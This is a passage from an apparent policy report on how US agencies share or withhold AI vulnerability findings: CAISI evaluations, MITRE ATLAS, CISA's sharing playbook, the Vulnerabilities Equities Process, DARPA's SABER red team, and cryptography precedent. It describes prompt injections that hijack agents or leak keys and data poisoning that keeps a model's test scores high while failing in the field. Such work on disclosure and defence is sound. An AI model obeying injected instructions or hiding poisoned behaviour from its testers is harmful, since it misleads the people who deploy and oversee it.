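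The same assessment suggests that fear of misuse is not CAISI's only reason for keeping tests private. PortBench, which tests rewriting software tools in another programming language, is private although it poses no obvious danger. CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking challenges, is public, but the challenges come from an existing teaching platform. Developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model's scores on that test mean little. CAISI refers to this problem when it calls one of its own software tests "uncontaminated". The same concern could justify keeping HijackEval private even if its attacks were harmless.

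### Which evaluations CAISI publishes

CAISI has published assessments of several Chinese models, using American models for comparison. The first large one, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American systems on 19 benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found that hijackers could more easily get the DeepSeek models to send phishing emails, run malware and hand over login details. It later published scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and, in May 2026, an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

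Most of CAISI's work on unreleased models is not public. When it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations for AI developers, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Companies would probably not hand over such models if the government published every weakness it found. As a result, American buyers can read more from CAISI about the faults of Chinese models than about those of the American models they are more likely to use.

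In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a newspaper story based on unnamed sources. Two assessments appeared afterward. The one on GLM-5.2 is dated July 8 but includes a figure from July 17. The other, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), came out on July 23 and covered the model's hacking ability, with no results on hijacking. The order may have applied only to American models, since both assessments concern Chinese ones, or it may have taken effect later.

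By November the center had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Members of Congress had started asking why in August. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. It had also lost staff and had no permanent director, and the shortage of people may partly explain why it stopped publishing.

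On November 24 the center published draft guidance on how to run evaluations, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until February 22. "SI", short for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI. The draft does not report on any particular model.

The White House has been more secretive about its own testing rules. In August 2026 it finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration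 then declined to produce key documents.

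## Public catalogues and restricted channels for AI vulnerabilities

After the Gray Swan competition, AI companies received the attacks that had beaten their models, while the public saw only a small sample. Several standing arrangements divide information in a similar way. MITRE publishes a catalogue of attack techniques but shares incident reports only with members of a separate scheme. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, has rules on who may see the information companies give it about attacks on AI.

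### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a free online catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide for security analysts, it began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE made with Microsoft and other organizations in 2020 and relaunched as ATLAS a year later. Microsoft was open about attacks on its own products. At least seven case studies carry the matrix's original date of October 23, 2020, and three of them describe attacks on Microsoft systems. Microsoft's red teams carried out two of these attacks. In the third, from 2016, users of the message board 4chan got the company's chatbot Tay to produce abuse.

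MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders attack ordinary computer networks, so security teams that use ATT&CK already know the layout. In its fact sheet, MITRE recommends ATLAS for assessing threats and planning internal red team exercises.

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, whereas ATLAS describes an attack from beginning to end. A "tactic" is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as gathering information, getting access to a model or avoiding detection. A "technique" is a way to achieve it. A case study lists, in order, the techniques used in one attack. A "mitigation" is a defense against particular techniques.

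The July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS has 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 narrower sub-techniques. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, gives the same total of 178 techniques, along with 68 case studies and 37 mitigations. MITRE marks each case as an "incident", meaning a real attack or security failure, or as an "exercise", usually by researchers. In one incident, two people in China fooled the face recognition system of a government tax office and fraudulently collected $77 million. But 17 of the 20 latest cases by number are exercises, so ATLAS is better evidence of which attacks are possible than of which are common.

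One of the techniques is reading public research. MITRE warns that attackers will probably look for papers on the weaknesses of their target's type of model, and for existing attack code. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains such code. MITRE rates the technique "demonstrated", one step below "realized", so it apparently had evidence from exercises but not from real attacks.

### The evasion of Cylance's detector

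In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced a way around Cylance's antivirus software, which used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. A simple addition to a malicious file could make the software accept it. ATLAS lists this as an exercise. The entry starts with reconnaissance, when the researchers studied Cylance's public talks and patent filings, and ends with the software failing to detect malicious files.

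MITRE's term "universal" is too strong for the method. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a CERT/CC warning sponsored by CISA, reports that the method worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, and on 50% in Cylance's own tests. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, thought an attacker would need little effort or skill even at the lower rate.

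Loeb (2019) reported in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight published the finding on July 18 without first warning Cylance. Cylance issued a patch three days later, and CERT/CC published its warning on August 1. The patch added checks for tampering, limited the influence of any one group of features on the result, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

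Cylance considered the flaw fully repaired. CERT/CC disagreed, writing that "we do not expect an easy solution" because the weakness is common in machine learning. CERT/CC thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to evade detection, though it knew of no public evidence specific to files. It also expected Skylight's method of finding the weakness to work on other companies' products.

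The case shows that a particular flaw can be hard to separate from a general technique. Cylance could patch its own product, but readers could also learn from Skylight's report how to look for similar flaws in products whose makers had received no warning. CERT/CC responded with general advice that developers keep older detection methods alongside machine learning and test their products with public attack software, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. This federally sponsored group was recommending the toolbox four months before GARD was due to start.

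Officials and companies also had no settled way to record such a flaw. CERT/CC's warning lists no identifier from CVE, MITRE's public list of known software flaws. But a similar evasion of Proofpoint's email filter, also from 2019, received one, according to ATLAS.

### Publishing flaws after the repair

ATLAS describes many flaws in named products as well as general techniques. But MITRE draws heavily on published reports, and the manufacturer has often fixed the flaw by the time the entry appears. For example, Microsoft told Anthropic on April 29, 2026, that hidden instructions could make one of its Claude coding tools reveal secret keys. Anthropic blocked the attack on May 5, Microsoft described it publicly on June 5, and MITRE added it to ATLAS on July 31.

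Some ATLAS entries include the text of a prompt injection, which is close to publishing a working attack. One covers a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's software for building agents, that Microsoft had already described and fixed. Including the text therefore gives little help to anyone attacking an updated system, although it could help someone write a variation.

MITRE also plans to release software that simulates attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. MITRE intended to put an initial version on its public code page and later connect it to Caldera, its tool for simulating network attacks. With this software, ATLAS would be closer to DARPA's Armory, which is also a software tool, than to NIST's taxonomy.

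### Whether ATLAS is a government decision

MITRE runs research centers for federal agencies, so it has good reason not to publish anything those agencies think is dangerous. Government bodies are among the collaborators on its ATLAS catalogue, which NIST recommends to its readers.

None of this shows that an agency decided to publish ATLAS. Much of the recent work came through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a membership organization. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 contributors, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Siemens and Fujitsu. Seven of them are headquartered outside the United States, so a rule limiting ATLAS to Americans would be awkward. Cunningham and Dotter do not name a funder, and it is unclear how much federal money, if any, pays for the catalogue.

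ATLAS is therefore good evidence that the government tolerates detailed public catalogues of attacks, and that a company close to the government thinks they are useful. It is much weaker evidence of official policy than GARD, because DARPA wrote GARD's terms and paid its contractors.

### Incident reports for members only

MITRE restricts access to data on unpublished incidents. In October 2024 it opened a website where anyone can report an attack on, or a failure of, an AI system in use. It shares the resulting data, which is protected and anonymized, only with what it calls "trusted contributors". IT Brew (2024) described this as an exchange in which an organization submits an incident and gets membership in return.

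A report can cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim discovered the problem. CTID (2024) based the report format on STIX, an existing standard for threat information, so that organizations could exchange reports quickly. CTID compared the scheme to MITRE's work on CVE, but CVE, unlike the scheme, is open to anyone.

The restriction is meant to encourage reporting, because a bank is less likely to report a failure if it expects its customers to read about it. But it can also keep the information from organizations that need it. A small company or university group that has had no incident has nothing to exchange, and Draper hoped to reach such users by giving GARD's tools to everyone.

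It is unclear how active the scheme is in 2026. When Cunningham and Dotter listed the CTID project's achievements in May, they mentioned monthly updates to ATLAS and a first "rapid response" report on a new incident, but not the sharing scheme.

Researchers can also report a flaw to the company responsible, but many companies are not ready to receive such reports. Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established policy for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. They most consistently accepted reports about data access, authorization and the copying of models, and most often excluded false answers and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). A researcher with a new jailbreak may therefore have no official way to report it privately and have to choose between publishing it and keeping quiet.

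The largest developers also share information about weaknesses, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

### CISA's playbook

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on January 14, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains how developers, suppliers and users of AI can share information with the agency and its partners through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of government bodies and companies. Participation is voluntary. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the playbook covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents and sets out what CISA will do with the information.

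The sender controls how widely the information may be shared by attaching a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a marking system that security teams use in many countries. Red limits it to the individual recipients. Amber lets them share it within their organization and with clients who need it, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Green allows sharing in the wider security community but not publication, and clear sets no limit on sharing. CISA marked its own fact sheet clear. A company could label a report about a weakness in its model amber, then relabel it clear once it had a fix.

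These labels are much more flexible than classification. The information stays unclassified, so an engineer at a private company can receive it without a security clearance. But the protocol is a convention that depends largely on recipients keeping their word.

GovFresh's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* lists the protections that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share threat information under it. These companies keep their legal privileges and their rights in proprietary material. The information they share is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and regulators cannot use it in enforcement.

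Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) reported that Congress let the 2015 act's protections lapse in September 2025. Congress then turned to short-term remedies, so a company deciding in early 2026 whether to tell CISA about a flaw could not be confident that the protections would last. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, had also closed a council where officials and companies discussed threats to critical infrastructure.

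DHS has since replaced the council with ANCHOR-CI, which lacks the old council's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Those protections had let executives discuss incidents in a group with less fear of regulators or antitrust lawsuits. CISA's playbook gives companies a procedure for sharing information, but the legal reasons to use it have weakened since its publication.

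### The proposed AI sharing center

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration proposed another channel, an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is a body through which organizations, usually in one industry, exchange warnings about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that DHS was to establish the AI-ISAC with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

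Some of the people who already do this work doubted that a new body was necessary. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own center, welcomed the attention to threat sharing but wanted the government to use the existing centers. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, but its position is reasonable. A bank's chatbot is part of the bank's network, and an attack on one may involve the other, so a separate center for AI could miss part of the attack.

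The proposal had made little visible progress by February 2026. Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He said the administration wanted to get the relationship with industry right. DHS does not seem to have announced a launch since, and CAISI, one of the three bodies responsible, has lost staff.

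### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a federal agency discovers a software flaw that isn't publicly known, it must choose between helping the manufacturer fix it and keeping it for the government's own use. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the procedure for making that choice. The White House published the current charter in November 2017.

An agency submits a flaw for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The National Security Agency administers the process, and a board of officials from intelligence, military, law enforcement and civilian agencies weighs the competing interests, or "equities". Disclosing a flaw protects everyone who uses the product, while keeping it secret lets the government exploit it for spying, criminal investigations or military operations. The board can also take a middle course, such as publishing advice that reduces the risk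 without revealing the flaw. The charter favors disclosure in most cases, with exceptions that include flaws the government learned about under a nondisclosure agreement.

The charter does not mention AI models, and how it applies to them depends on the type of weakness. Semantic Kernel's flaw was partly an ordinary programming error, because the software ran text from a user's request as code. The process would clearly have applied if an agency had found the flaw first. GARD's attacks would not have qualified, because DARPA allowed only published attacks.

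A new prompt that hijacks a particular commercial agent is harder to classify. It exploits a weakness in an information system, which suggests that the process should cover it. But the charter excludes the misuse of a product's existing features, and language models are designed to follow written instructions. The attacks that US AI Safety Institute staff helped devise for the January 2025 tests raise this question because they were new and worked on a named product. The government does not appear to have said publicly which reading it accepts.

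Even if the process applies, the lack of a reliable patch complicates the choice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that flaws in machine learning models are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws and may be harder to patch, but can be easy to exploit. RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* traces many weaknesses of generative AI to the data, the model's design and its training objectives, and likewise finds that many can be only partly patched. It recommends safeguards in the surrounding system and constant monitoring. Officials have had time to consider the problem, since CSET and a Stanford program held a workshop in July 2022 on how AI vulnerabilities compare with traditional ones.

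For an ordinary flaw, the board can expect disclosure to lead to a patch, which protects users and ends the flaw's value for spying. The case for secrecy is stronger when a flaw in a model has no complete fix, because telling the manufacturer protects users less and a leak could give criminals a method that works for years. But the manufacturer could still limit what the model is allowed to do, and the government would lose less by disclosing a flaw it could keep exploiting. Secrecy is also riskier when an attack works on many models, because a rival might discover it by studying any one of them.

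The board would also have to decide whom to tell. Cylance could update its customers' software automatically, but CERT/CC expected other companies' products to have the same kind of weakness. A private warning to one company would leave other companies' customers and anyone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model exposed. Warning all of them would be close to publishing the vulnerability.

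## DARPA's SABER program, where attack methods are kept secret

On January 29, 2025, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program whose researchers need DARPA's permission to publish anything about their work. SABER pays for a red team, a group authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The targets are self-driving ground vehicles and drones. DARPA chose systems that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years, according to its announcement, *Future Program* (2025). The office that ran GARD also runs SABER.

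### The gap between laboratory and field

DARPA started the program mainly because nobody knew how well published attacks work in the field. In its March 12 solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA wrote that most earlier researchers had given the attacker full control of the input and full access to the model. An attacker on a battlefield usually has neither. The light and weather change, and the vehicle and the object it is sensing may both be moving. DARPA therefore treated the published results as an upper limit and said it was unknown whether real attacks would reach it. MITRE's APRICOT photographs had already shown part of the gap between research conditions and the field.

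The Pentagon had established procedures for testing its equipment's cybersecurity, but none for testing whether an enemy could defeat the AI inside. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers also hadn't fully explored how an adversary might combine different kinds of attack.

Under the plan, several contractors develop attack methods and another assembles them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. A "blue team" of existing government research projects supplies the vehicles and drones.

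SABER covers only attacks that work through the AI, such as altering a vehicle's sensor readings so that its software steers the wrong way. Taking over the steering directly is out of scope. DARPA also limited the program to models that interpret data, such as object detectors, and left out chatbots and other generative systems.

### The publication and security terms

For SABER, DARPA used the same test for publication as in GARD's solicitation but expected the opposite result. It wrote that either fundamental research could not meet the program's goals or the work would be highly likely to disclose the performance of military systems or manufacturing technologies critical to defense, without specifying which condition applied. Field tests on military vehicles would almost certainly meet the second.

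A bidder asked whether SABER would let a university subcontractor do fundamental research while the main contractor did restricted work, as GARD's terms had allowed. DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that SABER was a non-fundamental research program, so any publication would need the agency's review and approval.

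DARPA runs SABER at the Secret level, the middle of three classification levels, but expected some of the work to be controlled unclassified information (CUI) or fully unclassified. A company leading a bid needed at least three managers who were US citizens with Secret clearances, and everyone at the exercises needs a clearance. Permanent residents can help with the unclassified research, which DARPA thought could make up a good part of the work between exercises. Much of SABER may therefore be unclassified, although its researchers still need permission to publish that work.

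The boundary between secret and unclassified work is not public. DARPA defined it in a security classification guide that is itself controlled unclassified information (CUI). The agency sent the guide only to eligible organizations that requested it by March 31, 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether DARPA classifies an attack method or only the method's effect on a particular vehicle.

Counter-AI techniques classified above Secret were out of scope. But DARPA told bidders that experience with them was "important to highlight", so it apparently expected some bidders to have it.

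### GARD and SABER compared

| | GARD (2019 terms) | SABER (2025 terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain why models are vulnerable, and build and test defenses | Build a red team and toolkit to attack the AI in military systems |
| Source of attacks | Published attacks only, adapted where necessary | Existing attacks and new ones |
| Targets | Research models; no military systems | Military ground vehicles and drones close to deployment |
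| Data | No military datasets; mostly public collections in practice | Sensor data from field exercises, and data for retraining the systems' models |
| Participants | Universities and companies, including foreign ones | US organizations only; Secret clearances for exercises |
| Classified proposals | Not accepted | Accepted |
| Publication | No restrictions expected on fundamental research | DARPA's permission required |
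| Software | Testbed expected to be open source | Toolkit for red teams in the US government |

Most of the differences follow from the choice of targets. Once DARPA decided to test military vehicles under realistic conditions, it could hardly let researchers publish the results freely or invite foreign laboratories to observe. Making new attacks a major goal was a separate decision, because DARPA could have tested only published attacks on the same vehicles and still kept the results secret.

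DARPA changed so many terms at once between GARD and SABER that comparing the two programs does not show which change would have been enough to make it choose secrecy. GARD's rules excluded new attacks on public models where no military system was involved, and SABER's restrictions would cover such an attack only if a contractor developed it for the program.

### What combining attacks adds

Bastian (2025) wrote in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders, that nobody had yet combined physical, AI, cyber and electronic warfare attacks in the way a military red team would need. His diagram of a typical system marks eight places where an attacker could interfere, including the surroundings, sensors, stored training data and model. He said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier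 work had been "overly focused on the model."

A cyber intrusion can give an attacker the access that laboratory researchers usually assume. An intruder who copies a vehicle's model becomes a white-box attacker and no longer has to hope that an attack built on a similar model will transfer. Poisoning also requires access, because the attacker has to change the training data. DARPA gave the example of an intruder who corrupts the data so that the model does badly in one kind of environment but still performs well on test ranges. Ordinary testing could easily miss this flaw.

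Electronic warfare uses directed energy, such as radio signals, to interfere with sensors. It can change what a system perceives without a printed pattern in front of it. This matters because many vehicles have several kinds of sensor, and a patch that fools a camera may have no effect on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. DARPA told bidders that the red team would have to consider effects on multiple sensors.

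An attacker can choose among these methods more easily with knowledge of the system, such as which sensors the vehicle carries, the angle from which they capture an object, and how the vehicle's operators collect data and retrain the model.

Disclosing a combined attack could therefore provide a large marginal uplift even if every technique in it is already published. A reader can't learn from the papers which combination stops a particular vehicle or how to get into its network. GARD's release included little information of this kind.

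DARPA also told bidders that it was looking for attacks that "can be used against a variety of systems/components", and Bastian expected the procedures to apply to new battlefield systems. A general method reveals less about any one American vehicle, which weakens DARPA's stated reason for restricting its publication. But such a method is also more useful to an enemy, and a civilian developer has more to gain from knowing about it. DARPA's public terms did not distinguish general methods from findings about a single vehicle.

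### Open research in a secret program

SABER draws heavily on public research. In the January 2025 notice, DARPA cited four publicly available papers on altered inputs, poisoning, adversarial patches and model stealing. Bastian cited another, the 2017 paper by Eykholt and colleagues on the road-sign stickers described in NIST's taxonomy.

Bastian states on one of his slides that no adequate tools exist for red teams working in the field. He credits the slide's pictures to the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, GARD's main attack library, and to a Microsoft article about another testing tool. He evidently knew of the open tools and thought the military needed more.

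DARPA wants the red team to keep adding techniques as they emerge, so SABER will continue to benefit from research that others publish while sharing little of its own. If the government had restricted all research on attacks, the program would have had much less to start from. Rivals can also use the same papers.

Each exercise opens with a baseline experiment in which the red team uses only existing techniques and tools. If most of these are public, the baseline will be the best available measure of how much open attack research helps someone trying to stop a real military vehicle. The results would be useful evidence on whether DARPA was right to release GARD's tools, but the public may never see them.

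### Attack without defense

When a bidder asked about defense, DARPA answered that SABER "is interested in vulnerability assessment, but is not interested in defense," despite the word "Securing" in the program's name. Making the blue team's systems more robust is out of scope, although DARPA promised to give that team feedback. The program can therefore improve security only if the vehicles' developers or buyers act on what the red team finds.

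Another bidder asked whether ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones would qualify. DARPA said they were "certainly within scope." DARPA allowed such work but did not plan it, as the blue team supplies the systems for all eight scheduled experiments. But DARPA's intended users include US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's operational test office, and an office that runs Army simulation and training. Bastian also named the National Security Agency as a partner in his interview with SIGNAL Media. The toolkit could be used to defeat foreign drones as well as to test American ones.

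Using the attacks offensively would give DARPA another reason to keep them secret, though it did not mention offensive use in the solicitation. A country that learns how an attack works can change its drones to resist it. Publishing GARD's defenses had a similar drawback.

### How DARPA scores the attacks

The red team will try to slow the ground vehicle as it drives to a destination. In the later exercise, the team will try to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The team starts without passwords, hidden access or copies of the models. DARPA plans to vary what the team knows, from white-box access down to what it calls "hidden-box", which apparently means the attacker can't query the model.

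To score the attacks, DARPA defined a measure called AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise. A lower P, T or C gives a higher score.

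Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 miles an hour to 12, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5 and C is 0.4, ARTE is 2. DARPA's target for the final experiment in each exercise is 40% above the baseline, or 2.8 in this example. The team could exceed that without slowing the vehicle further by halving the time and cost, which gives 2.86. If time and cost stayed the same, the team would have to slow the vehicle to about 3 miles an hour.

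The measure makes sense for a red team, since an attack that takes months to prepare is less of a threat in battle. But an outsider could learn little from an ARTE score without the figures behind it, even if DARPA published one. The measure also rewards quick, cheap attacks, which would help an unskilled attacker most if they leaked.

### Contracts and schedule

DARPA extended the proposal deadline from May 6 to June 3, 2025, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025). The agency had told bidders to plan for an early November start, but the earliest known contracts date from February 1, 2026.

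BAE Systems received one of these contracts, worth $3,888,370, according to DARPA's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). HigherGov's contract record, *HR001126CE029* (2026), shows another for Lockheed Martin, worth up to $4,699,075, and lists 51 bids. Both contracts run until January 31, 2028. On May 4, 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that it shares with Scientific Systems Company. The three awards total up to about $12.6 million.

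Kitware, which is leading work on physical attacks, opens its announcement by promising techniques "to protect against" attacks, but then describes only attack methods and evaluation software. Similarly, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) says the contractors will develop "counter-AI techniques" to assess military AI, although its headline says they will defend it. The defensive descriptions fit the program's long-term aim better than the work DARPA is paying for.

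The 24-month program begins with four months of preparation, followed by nine months for the ground-vehicle exercise, nine for the drone exercise and two to finish. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

If the schedule began in February 2026, the baseline experiment on ground vehicles would have been due in June and the third experiment in November. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. DARPA may be behind this schedule, since Kitware did not announce its award until May. No experimental results appear to be public.

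### Who cannot learn from the findings

Developers of civilian off-road vehicles may lose the most from this secrecy. One bidder assumed in a question that the ground target would be a vehicle from RACER, DARPA's program for off-road self-driving, and DARPA answered without correcting the name. RACER's software can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors. In January, DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) invited private investors to adapt the software for farming, construction, mining and transport. If the SABER red team finds a weakness in this software, civilian machines could have it too. Draper had defended GARD's openness by pointing to the danger of attacks on civilian vehicles.

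Some of these developers might still benefit indirectly. At least two companies, Field AI and Overland AI, grew out of RACER research. If either is on the blue team, it may receive feedback and fix the software it also sells to civilian customers. It might not explain the reason for the fix, however, and a competitor with a similar design would not learn about the flaw.

The secrecy also hurts university researchers, who supplied many of the methods. They cannot learn which laboratory attacks survive bad weather and moving cameras, so they may spend years on ones that don't matter outside the laboratory. If most published attacks fail in the field, civilian developers would also want to know, so they could spend their money on other risks. American allies may also lack this information for their own drones, since DARPA barred foreign organizations from the program and its public terms do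 not provide for sharing the results with allied governments.

DARPA plans to share the program's lessons within the government. It assigned the government team to compile its procedures and lessons "for further dissemination" and intended the toolkit for future red teams in the Pentagon and the "broader U.S. Government." Civilian agencies might therefore get the toolkit, but DARPA has not promised access to private companies outside the program.

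The Vulnerabilities Equities Process might offer another route to disclosure if the red team found an ordinary programming error in a commercial product. DARPA has not said publicly whether it would submit SABER's findings for that review.

The clearest way for SABER's findings to reach civilian developers is through DARPA's publication review, which can approve papers as well as block them. A contractor could ask to publish a general finding, such as that a certain class of published attack rarely works on vehicles with several kinds of sensor, without naming the vehicle or giving the method. DARPA has announced no plan to produce such papers, and contractors have little incentive to write them unless DARPA asks.

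## Cryptography as the model for open testing

When DARPA released GARD's tools, Draper said the program was following the example of cryptography, where open attempts to break systems had improved the technology. Cryptographers came to work this way only after a long dispute with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. In late 2026 the NSA again sought limits on research into breaking ciphers, this time at AI companies.

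### Kerckhoffs's principle

A cipher is a way to scramble a message so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can read it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, later said designers should assume that "the enemy knows the system."

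Thousands of soldiers, clerks and manufacturers may handle a cipher machine, and sooner or later the enemy will capture, buy or steal one. An army can quickly replace a lost key, but if its security relies on a secret design that the enemy has learned, it has to replace all its cipher machines.

Designers who assume that the enemy knows the design lose little by showing it to outside experts, who may find a flaw before the enemy does. The chipmaker NXP instead kept the cipher secret in its Mifare Classic, a chip used in millions of transit cards. Researchers worked out the cipher by examining the chip, and in 2008 a team at Radboud University showed how to copy the cards. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the team from publishing, but the court refused.

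Kerckhoffs's principle is not enough to support Draper's argument. It concerns what designers should assume about the enemy and does not require them to publish anything. The NSA still keeps some of its ciphers secret. The principle also does not settle whether someone who discovers an attack should publish it. GARD's testbed is largely a collection of attacks, so the closer precedent is how governments and cryptographers have treated attacks on ciphers.

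### The NSA's disputes with academic cryptographers

Until the mid-1970s, few Americans outside the NSA and a handful of companies did serious work on ciphers. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published a cipher designed at IBM and asked for comments, and in 1977 it adopted the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met agree on a secret over an open line.

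In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, without mentioning his employer. He warned that its members could violate arms export rules by presenting cryptography papers at meetings that foreigners attended. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later accepted this, but the letter worried researchers. At the society's symposium that October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself on the advice of a Stanford lawyer.

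In 1978 the government used a stronger power, the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets it forbid patent applicants from discussing their inventions. It issued secrecy orders to George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who had designed a cipher device, and to a group of private inventors who had developed a voice scrambler. After public protests, it lifted both orders within months.

Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then tried to negotiate. In a speech in January 1979, he warned that open publication on ciphers could harm national security. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought academics and the NSA together in a study group. In 1981 the group recommended voluntary pre-publication review, in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA and the agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented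 because he thought even voluntary restraints would harm research.

A 1989 case showed that the NSA could do little if someone refused to cooperate. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented, had designed new ciphers at Xerox. Xerox submitted his paper for review, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet.

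The government had more success with an attack that academics did not yet know about. In 1974, IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and learns about the key from how the encrypted versions differ. The designers strengthened DES against this attack but, after talks with the NSA, kept their reasons secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons would have revealed a method that worked on many other ciphers and deprived the United States of an advantage. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, rediscovered the method and published it around 1990.

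Secrecy therefore preserved the advantage for about 16 years. But it also left design choices in DES unexplained, which led critics to suspect that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness. The cipher was stronger in this respect than they feared, but they had no way to check.

### The AES competition

The NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a short, 56-bit key for DES. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

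NIST was already looking for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and this time it held an open competition. In September 1997 it invited designs from anyone in the world. Entrants had to publish their designs in full, explain their choices and agree to let everyone use their design for free if it won. NIST accepted 15 entries and held three public conferences, where the contestants presented attacks on one another's ciphers. At the first conference, other cryptographers found an attack on Magenta, an entry from Deutsche Telekom.

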